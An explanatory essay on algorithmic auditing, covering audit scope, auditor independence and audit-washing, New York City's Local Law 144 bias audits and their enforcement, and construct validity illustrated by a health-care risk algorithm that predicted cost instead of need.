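# Can algorithmic auditing do more than certify compliance with metrics? Audit scope, auditor independence and accountability

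## What is an algorithmic audit, and what can it be asked to judge?

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, assesses an algorithmic system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone to account. Such systems include credit scores, social media feeds, chatbots and software that sorts job applications. Regulators, consultancies, law firms, journalists, campaign groups and academics carry out these audits. Some laws require them, including New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest online platforms to undergo one every year. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, describes auditing as the main means of regulating AI everywhere, and worries that it could become the only one.

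In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, Goodman and Trehu point out that the word "audit" in a law may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data. The confusion is partly historical, since the term came into computing from two sources.

### Two traditions

The better-known sense of "audit" comes from finance. A company's managers publish accounts, and an auditor goes through the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are right. The company must open its books, and Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that this duty makes the financial auditor's job much easier. The auditor provides assurance, a professional's stated degree of confidence that a claim meets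 its criterion.

The accounting firm PwC has proposed applying the financial audit model to AI largely unchanged. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that reviewed AI accountability in 2024, PwC suggested that management should first assert that its system complies with a standard, and a third party should then give assurance on that assertion. This approach requires a standard to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules for this, but commenters to NTIA disagreed about whether independent AI audits were even possible before the field had settled its criteria.

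The second tradition comes from social science. From the 1960s, researchers in the United States wanted to know whether employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws. Asking them would not have helped much, so the researchers sent testers. Christian Sandvig, who studies online platforms, described the method to Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca. Two people, one black and one white, or one woman and one man, ask the same landlord for a room. A single refusal proves little, but a pattern shows over many such pairs, and the researcher doesn't need to know the landlord's motives or obtain the landlord's consent. The method does involve deception, because the testers don't want the room.

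The method interests Sandvig because it allows an audit without transparency. Researchers can pose as users of a search engine or a social network, collect the results, and look for worrying patterns across all of them. They may never learn why the system behaves as it does, but Sandvig thinks they may not need to, because detecting the harm is enough reason to tell the company to fix it.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) lists two uses for audits, which are giving an account of what is happening inside a system and verifying requirements. These uses match this history fairly well, since testers mostly do the first and accountants the second. Today's algorithmic auditors borrow from both, often without saying which.

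### The parts of an audit

In a hypothetical case, a landlord with several thousand flats buys software that scores applicants on their risk of not paying rent, then offers viewings to those with the best scores. The city requires the landlord to commission an audit. The landlord is the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. The auditor judges the evidence, here the landlord's records, against a criterion, which is a rule, standard or threshold. The criterion might be a metric, a number computed from the system's behaviour, such as the ratio between the shares of black and white applicants who get a viewing. The auditor then reports a finding to a reader, in this case the city's housing office, which is supposed to act on it.

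*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into four stages. Auditors discover which harms to look for, identify the standard to apply, analyse performance, and then communicate the result and press for action. The first two stages come before any measurement, so by the time someone computes a ratio for the landlord, someone has already decided to compare viewings by race and how large a gap is too large.

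Audits differ in who conducts them. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. Birhane and colleagues count this as an audit only if those staff are separate enough from the team that built the system, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check on its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance". In a commissioned external audit, the auditee hires an outside firm, either by choice or because a law requires it. In an uninvited external audit, journalists, academics or campaigners choose the target themselves and work without a contract. They struggle to get inside information and risk retaliation when they publish.

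Birhane and colleagues call any auditor under contract to the audit's target "internal", even a hired outsider, so the "independent auditors" named in the Digital Services Act are internal auditors in their scheme. The target usually selects and pays these auditors. Auditor independence means freedom from financial, organisational and personal ties to the target that could distort the audit's scope, its findings or their publication, and it comes in degrees. NTIA calls independence foundational to auditing in other fields, but how much it matters for AI is partly an empirical question.

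Auditors can also examine different targets. One is a model (the part of the landlord's software that turns an application into a score). Another is a product in use (the software together with the letting agents who follow or override the score). A third is an organisation, with its procedures for buying, checking and correcting such tools. A good result for one does not carry over to the others. A model can be accurate in testing, for example, while the agents ignore it for applicants they like. Birhane and colleagues add a wider target, the "ecosystem" of people around a system, and cite a study in which researchers held workshops about child-welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families. In a sample of 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, Birhane and colleagues counted only 15 abstracts of this kind.

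### Conformity, validity and purpose

Suppose the city has borrowed its threshold from US employment practice, where tests for disparate impact generally check whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 252 of 600 black applicants get a viewing, the selection rates are 50% and 42%. The second rate is 84% of the first, so the tool passes.

That answers the conformity question, which is whether the system meets the criterion. Answering it takes work, because the auditor has to establish that the records are complete and that the landlord has not left out a block of flats where the figures look worse. A compliance audit is one whose remit is limited to this question.

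The city presumably adopted its threshold because it wanted applicants to have an equal chance of getting a flat, not just a viewing. An auditor could follow the same 1,600 people one step further. Suppose 300 of the white applicants (30%) and 108 of the black applicants (18%) sign a lease. The ratio is now 0.6. The criterion was the problem, although the first calculation was correct. To find that problem, an auditor has to ask the validity question, which is whether the criterion measures what it is supposed to stand for.

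The vendor's claim that the scores predict unpaid rent raises the same question. If the vendor checked its predictions against eviction filings, it used a proxy, a substitute for something it could not measure directly. Some landlords file after one late payment and others hardly ever file. A strict landlord's tenant therefore looks like a worse risk than an identical tenant of a lenient landlord, and high accuracy in predicting filings is weak evidence that the scores predict who pays the rent.

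Suppose the vendor and the landlord repair all of this, so that lease rates are equal across groups and the scores match real payment records. The objective, what the landlord built or bought the system to achieve, is still to let flats to the people least likely to fall behind. Applicants with low or irregular incomes are ranked last, and if every landlord in the city buys the tool, they are ranked last everywhere. The purpose question is whether that objective is justified and whether anyone should use the system at all. There are respectable answers on both sides. The landlord bears the loss when a tenant stops paying, and may pass it on to the other tenants, but a public rent guarantee might protect the landlord without shutting anyone out. Evidence helps, such as how large the arrears are and where refused applicants end up living, but it does not settle the question alone.

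Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation. A substantive audit is one whose remit includes validity, purpose or both.

The boundaries depend on the criterion's wording. If the city's rule required landlords to show that there is no less harmful way to cover arrears, part of the purpose question would become a conformity question that a fairly ordinary auditor could check. Someone would still have had to decide that landlords should have to show this.

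### Scope and independence

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, charts assessments on two separate axes, scope of inquiry and degree of independence. An outside assessor therefore does not necessarily ask broader questions than an inside one. Independence falls as the company gains control over which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and what becomes public. The chart divides scope into four bands.

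| Scope, after Bogen | What the assessor does | For the invented letting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a fixed list | Interviews refused applicants about what happened next |
| Structured | Works through a set list of harms or rights | Reviews the tool against a catalogue of human rights |
| Focused | Studies one harm by several methods | Traces racial discrimination from advert to lease |
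| Specific | Applies a defined metric or requirement | Computes the ratio of viewing rates |

An effort can fall almost anywhere on the chart. Academics with no tie to the landlord might compute only the ratio, while the landlord's own staff might run the open-ended interviews. Bogen traces many of the specific tests back to the housing studies with paired testers, and notes that a defined number is good at triggering action because it is easy to compare and hard to dismiss. But it also hides whatever it doesn't measure. Broad inquiry has no fixed method, so an organisation can avoid the topics that implicate its own product. Bogen advises matching scope and independence to the goal, and not pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry.

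The bands do not correspond exactly to the three questions. Specific tests mostly answer the conformity question. Focused studies often expose a bad criterion, as when auditors trace applicants through to the lease. But even in an exploratory search, auditors can list many harms to reduce without asking whether the landlord should be ranking people at all.

### What the published definitions allow

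*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the narrowest of the recent definitions. It describes an audit as systematic, independent and based on evidence, and as typically assessing "compliance with predefined standards, regulations, or ethical guidelines". "Predefined" is the most important word, because it means the auditor applies criteria set elsewhere. Such an audit can judge little besides conformity, unless one of the ethical guidelines addresses whether a system should exist.

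Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its explicit or implied objective. They state explicitly that the definition does not specify the type of criterion. An expectation can be as exact as the 80% threshold or as loose as a statement of principles, and some auditors test legal compliance while others work from moral claims. All three questions therefore fit, provided that someone states the expectation, for example "Landlords should not rank people by predicted poverty". The definition does exclude abstract research on fairness that examines no real system and has nobody to hold accountable.

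The third definition comes from *Auditing AI*, a short 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, a group of eleven authors that includes Metaxa and Sandvig. In the wording Diakopoulos quotes, an audit is "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. Read literally, this means an audit evaluates the standards themselves, which would directly raise the validity question. That reading may put too much weight on the word "of". Guillaud reads the definition more modestly, as referring to standards grounded in what the law requires.

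The definition allows an auditor to judge a system's purpose but does not require it. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review from an academic network, quotes the authors' hope that audits will help people know "when to use (or not use) AI systems", and a decision not to use a system is a judgement on its purpose. However, *Book: Auditing AI* (Matias, 2026), a co-author's announcement of the volume, looks forward to a future in which AI reliably supports organisational goals, and seems to take those goals as given.

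### Reports and those who act on them

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to explain its conduct to another, which can demand the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The second party, called an accountability forum, may be a regulator, a court, a legislature or, more loosely, the public. An auditor is usually neither party. The auditor supplies information, but Diakopoulos stresses that this information does not guarantee accountability until a forum has understood and applied it. Sandvig similarly told the Canadian parliamentarians that after a worrying finding, some other mechanism, such as a court case, has to take over.

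In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents came to rely on. Rival airlines later noticed that their flights were missing from its search results and compiled the data, in what Penn Engineering counts among the earliest known AI audits. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, did not dispute the pattern. In testimony quoted by HASTAC, he called preferential display "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". A check against the owner's specification would have found no fault, because SABRE was doing what its owner wanted. The Board objected to the objective itself, and it had the authority to ban what it called display bias.

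An audit report can do harm if no forum backs the audit or its criterion is weak. Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Goodman and Trehu, writing for GMF, say it commonly happens when a firm audits itself without clear standards. Hiring outsiders does not prevent it if they only check the firm against its own goals, which Goodman and Trehu call an assessment and rank below an audit. They cite Google, which submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against its services.

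Their longest case, a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, is less clear-cut. The audit was not specifically about algorithms, and its team was led by Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their harsh 89-page report of July 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". GMF considers the auditors independent enough but still sees a risk of audit-washing, because the work followed no predetermined standard and nobody had the power to enforce the recommendations. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to implement more of the proposals but said the company would not make every change the auditors called for.

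## What does a metric-based audit certify, and what did New York's audit law achieve?

Facebook's civil rights auditors worked without a predetermined standard, whereas New York City prescribed the calculations an audit must include. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate such audits for commercial systems. Several research teams and one state agency have since studied the law's results,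 so New York is the best place to see what an audit built on a single metric can do.

### Which tools, and whose data

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the law covers. The department both wrote the rule and enforces the law. A tool is covered if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and the employer relies on that output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Coverage therefore depends partly on how the employer uses the tool. For example, an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 35% needs an audit, but would not need one if the two weights were swapped.

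The law also covers only the assessment of applicants for a specific position and of employees being considered for promotion. Software that searches a bank of CVs or selects people to invite to apply needs no audit, according to the question-and-answer guide in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers may pool their records, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. An employer with 100 applicants in a pool of 10,000 can therefore publish a reassuring figure that reveals almost nothing about its own hiring. If the historical data are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor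 may use test data instead, but the department has set no standard for either test data or statistical significance. Auditors may not infer race or sex from names or other clues. The calculation excludes applicants who did not state their race or sex, and the summary gives only the number excluded.

### The calculation

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied. This is the selection rate. The auditor then computes the impact ratio:

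impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A combination can show a larger gap than sex or race and ethnicity alone. In the department's main worked example, the ratio is 0.979 for women as a whole and at least 0.84 for every racial group, but 0.806 for Black men and 0.789 for Native American women.

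Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula.

An auditor may omit a group from the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and rate. The employer must post the summary, or a link to it, in the employment section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the figures for every group. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

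### No pass mark

The 80% threshold in the letting example comes from the four-fifths rule of US federal agencies. They generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold, so it calls for a closer look.

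Neither Local Law 144 nor the rule that implements it contains such a threshold. According to the department's guide, if an audit seems to show a disparate impact, the law "does not require any specific actions", although the employer must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination. In the rule's second worked example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The department presents this as a properly conducted audit, and under Local Law 144 the employer could post it and keep using the tool.

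A published bias audit therefore certifies only that someone with no financial stake in the employer or the vendor calculated the required figures within the past year, and that the employer made them public. No value of the impact ratio counts as failure, so the ratio is not strictly a criterion, and the employer has to meet only procedural ones. Gerchick and colleagues found much stronger claims in news coverage from the summer of 2023, including a report that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

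The council was relying on publicity to change behaviour. As Wright and colleagues reconstruct its reasoning, job seekers who can see the figures will make better choices, and employers and vendors who know this will prefer fairer tools. That could work without a pass mark, but only if the figures are reliable and people can find them.

### What small numbers can show

Suppose a tool selects 12 people from a group of 40. The selection rate is 0.30, as it was for the 100 women, but the estimate is much less certain. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

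0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) = 0.30 ± 0.14

or roughly 0.16 to 0.44. If the tool screened many such groups of 40, intervals calculated this way would contain its underlying selection rate about 95% of the time. Set against a men's rate of exactly 0.40, the impact ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 1.1. At one end the tool rejects this group drastically more often, and at the other it slightly favours them.

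Larger groups reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. For the original 200 men and 100 women, a standard calculation that allows for chance in both rates gives a ratio between about 0.53 and 1.06. The observed ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, but the data are also compatible with no difference between men and women. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the range narrows to about 0.67 to 0.84. The disparity is then clearly real, but the true ratio could still be on either side of 0.8.

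The rule does not require auditors to publish such a range, and some of the groups in its examples are tiny. The "culture fit" table includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two of whom scored above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If one more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00.

The 2% exclusion does not reliably solve this problem, because it depends on a group's share of the data and not on its size. Four people in a sample of 168 are 2.4%, so the auditor has to include them. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage points. The exclusion can also remove an unfavorable result from a report. In the department's main example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women. It rests on 17 of 2,571 applicants,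 well under 2%, so an auditor could omit it. A reader who knew to look could still recalculate it from the rate and the group size that the summary must disclose.

Missing data can distort the ratio more than chance does. Suppose the 200 men and 100 women are only the applicants who stated their sex, and the tool selected 80 of the men and 34 of the women, a ratio of 0.85. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected five of them. If all 50 were women, the women's true selection rate would be 39 out of 150, or 0.26, and the ratio would fall to 0.65. If all 50 were men, the ratio would rise to 1.00. The published summary would show 0.85 and a note that 50 people were of unknown sex. Gerchick and colleagues considered how missing demographic data might affect real published audits and found that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

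### What the ratio leaves out

The scoring rate has a weakness that more data would not fix. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at the London auditing firm Holistic AI, point out in *Local Law 144* that counting people above the median ignores how scores are spread elsewhere. In their theoretical examples, the city's metric appeared to underestimate bias. The problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 18 men and two women, the interview rates are 18% and 2%. The impact ratio for interviews, which is the one that matters to the applicants, is then 0.11.

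The audit also doesn't test whether the score predicts job performance. In the "culture fit" example, nobody has to show what the tool measures as culture fit or whether people with high scores turn out to be better colleagues. A tool that assigned scores at random would do extremely well in the audit, given enough applicants. The audit can also make a valid test look discriminatory. One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on impact ratios equates bias with a difference between groups. A test of a skill that the job requires may produce a low ratio if one group of applicants has had less training in it. The ratio alone can't distinguish that test from a discriminatory one. Doing so takes evidence of validity, which the law does not require.

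The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. According to Wright and colleagues, the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants. New York's required calculations would not have exposed that age bias.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rule also leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process around it, or some part of that process. Auditors must work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A recruiter who follows the tool's recommendations for some candidates and ignores them for others may create a disparity that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

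The audits don't compare tools with human recruiters either. NYU Langone Health told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in comments collected at the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a single year. An employer with that many applicants has to filter them somehow. Another commenter argued that the traditional filter, a person who scans a CV for ten seconds, is also biased and leaves no record that anyone could audit. That seems right, and it makes any published ratio harder to interpret, because a tool at 0.75 might be an improvement on the people it replaced. No law requires employers to disclose the bias of human reviewers, so a candidate deciding whether to ask for a human review can't compare that bias with the tool's.

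### The case for a narrow audit

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) accept many of these complaints in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* but still defend audits with a tightly defined scope. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another normative framework. Before starting, the auditor turns those requirements into a public list of conditions, each specific enough for the auditor to give an unambiguous opinion, based on the evidence, on whether the system satisfies it. The system complies only if it satisfies all of them.

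The procedure comes from financial auditing. The auditor first learns how the system works and where people use it, and the company then submits documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary view and checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. A published report gives the result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and a certificate records whether the system passed or failed. In Lam and colleagues' version for New York, the auditor reviews tests the company has already run. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, but argue that auditors who run the tests themselves are too involved to judge them impartially.

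Their argument for fixed criteria is good. If an auditor decides privately what to examine, a reader cannot tell whether a favourable opinion reflects a good system or a lenient auditor. A public list of criteria limits that discretion and lets readers compare tools and auditors. It also keeps audits cheap enough to repeat, which matters for organisations that run dozens or hundreds of algorithms.

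An audit with a narrow remit can still cover more than calculations. Lam and colleagues drew up 14 criteria for Local Law 144: eight on the disparate impact analysis, three on governance and three on risk assessment. Under these criteria, the company must justify what it counts as a favourable outcome, such as an interview or a job offer, and calculate whether differences between selection rates are statistically significant. It must also name someone responsible for the risk of bias who has enough influence to change the product.

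Suppose the company's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should then ask whether the company's metric accounts for page position. This brings part of the validity question into a compliance audit, because the auditor is judging whether the metric reflects what happens to applicants. Still, none of the 14 criteria requires evidence that the tool picks people who can do the job.

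Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can be no better than the law behind it. They criticise New York for specifying the ratios in detail without requiring anyone to reduce the bias, and point out that an employer can comply even if its tool fails the audit. A rival auditor can charge less to calculate only the ratios, and clients can shop for the most lenient opinion. Audits will also be comparable, as promised, only if auditors use the same list, and no list has yet been widely adopted. All of the framework's proponents work for BABL AI, which has sold these audits since 2022, so they have an interest in the law's success, though their criticisms of it don't serve that interest.

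### Very few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The team then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. The final count was 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

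An employer without a posted audit may be ignoring the law, may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its tool carries too little weight in the decision to be covered. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The study therefore can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Twenty-six employers answered the letters, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

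The published results were mostly favourable. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and only nine were below 0.8. They suspect that favourable results are more likely to reach the public, and companies do have an incentive to withhold unfavourable ones. By their calculation, the fine for ignoring the law cannot exceed $547,500 a year, whereas a low ratio on a company's own website could serve as evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. The high ratios are poor evidence either that New York's hiring tools are fair or that the metric is lenient, because nobody knows what the unpublished audits contain.

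Gerchick and colleagues got a similar result from a longer search. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all tracking software, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as an old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers knew of no central public register kept by the city, so their own collection is the fullest record of the audits produced under the law.

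Interviews help explain why there is so little to find. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Auditors also worried that the room for interpretation would let unscrupulous firms cherry-pick.

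### Two years of weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found that the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer who was allegedly breaking the law. Even with a working hotline, complaints would be a weak basis for enforcement, since a candidate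 who receives no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was used.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the review or consulted the city's technology office. This qualifies the argument that clear criteria make findings comparable, since both teams had the same detailed rule but reached very different counts because the department had not applied it properly. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither count covers the many employers who posted nothing.

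Sources disagree about how much the department could have done on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to open investigations without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings, the law allows proactive enforcement, but the department rarely used it.

The city could fix most of these failures of coverage and enforcement without changing the impact ratio. It could cover every tool that ranks applicants, whatever weight employers claim to give it, keep a public register, and inspect employers without waiting for complaints. Employers might then publish thousands of ratios, but many would still be based on a handful of people or on the share of each group above the median, and no employer would have to act on any of them. A better metric alone would have had just as little effect, since it would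 have improved only a few dozen reports that job seekers rarely find. New York's experience is therefore strong evidence about how employers behave when they can decide whether a law applies to them, but much weaker evidence about whether a well-enforced audit of selection rates would reduce discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it, or merely made it harder to monitor.

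### After the Comptroller's report

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. But it cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance, and declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. It also declined to research why complaints are so rare, although better complaint handling will help only if people complain.

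In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described the same duties under Local Law 144: an annual audit, a published summary and a notice. It mentioned no new threshold. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees.

Other states have not copied the annual audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated it as a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating. Local Law 144 does not prohibit discriminatory outcomes. Illinois employers must also tell employees about the AI, but the state postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires written notices instead of an audit. Connecticut courts may consider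 an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which will give employers some reason to run the tests, though not to publish them.

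## Can a system pass its audit while pursuing the wrong target?

New York's law does not require auditors of hiring tools to check whether a tool's scores are related to how well candidates would do the job. Any audit of a system that relies on a proxy can have the same gap. If the proxy is bad, the system can meet every audit criterion and still pursue the wrong target.

### Construct validity

Psychologists and political scientists have long dealt with this problem, since nobody can observe intelligence or ideology directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought methods from those fields to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They use "construct" to mean an unobservable quantity, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer a construct from what they can observe, and the inference always rests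 on assumptions. Someone who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, for example, assumes that a wealthy artist who earns little has a low status. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended construct, and an auditor who takes up the validity question is testing this.

A measurement should be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Because a repeatable measurement can still be wrong, Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of evidence for validity.

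| Kind of validity | What the tester asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | By income, a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A fuller index of status would place some people differently |
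| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its designers left out? | Status should go with what people buy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support interesting claims about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A benefits office misjudges incomes and underpays claimants |

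Britain's Universal Credit system totalled claimants' wages over a one-month window that began when they applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is "always a matter of degree", which makes it hard to assess in a pass-or-fail audit.

### A health system that predicted cost

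US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these tools.

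Outside researchers rarely see more than a tool's outputs. This team worked with a large academic hospital and had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity its developers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records. The sample covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

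The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

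The reason was the target the developers had trained the tool to predict, which was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. They assumed that sicker people cost more. That is true on average, but spending also depends on access to care. A patient who can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors has lower medical bills than an equally ill patient without those obstacles. Black patients in the sample cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a tool that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

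### What the 46.5% figure simulates

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which is an easy misreading of the paper's abstract. The researchers actually simulated swaps between white patients above the cut-off and Black patients below it. They swapped a pair if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows how large the disparity was at the cut-off, but it does not show what a better tool would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses from the patients' later records, which a real tool would have to predict.

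A separate experiment did change the target. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of that group was Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost thus nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than that of the swaps. It also selected patients who accounted for less spending, with the top 3% responsible for 12.1% of all costs rather than 16.5%.

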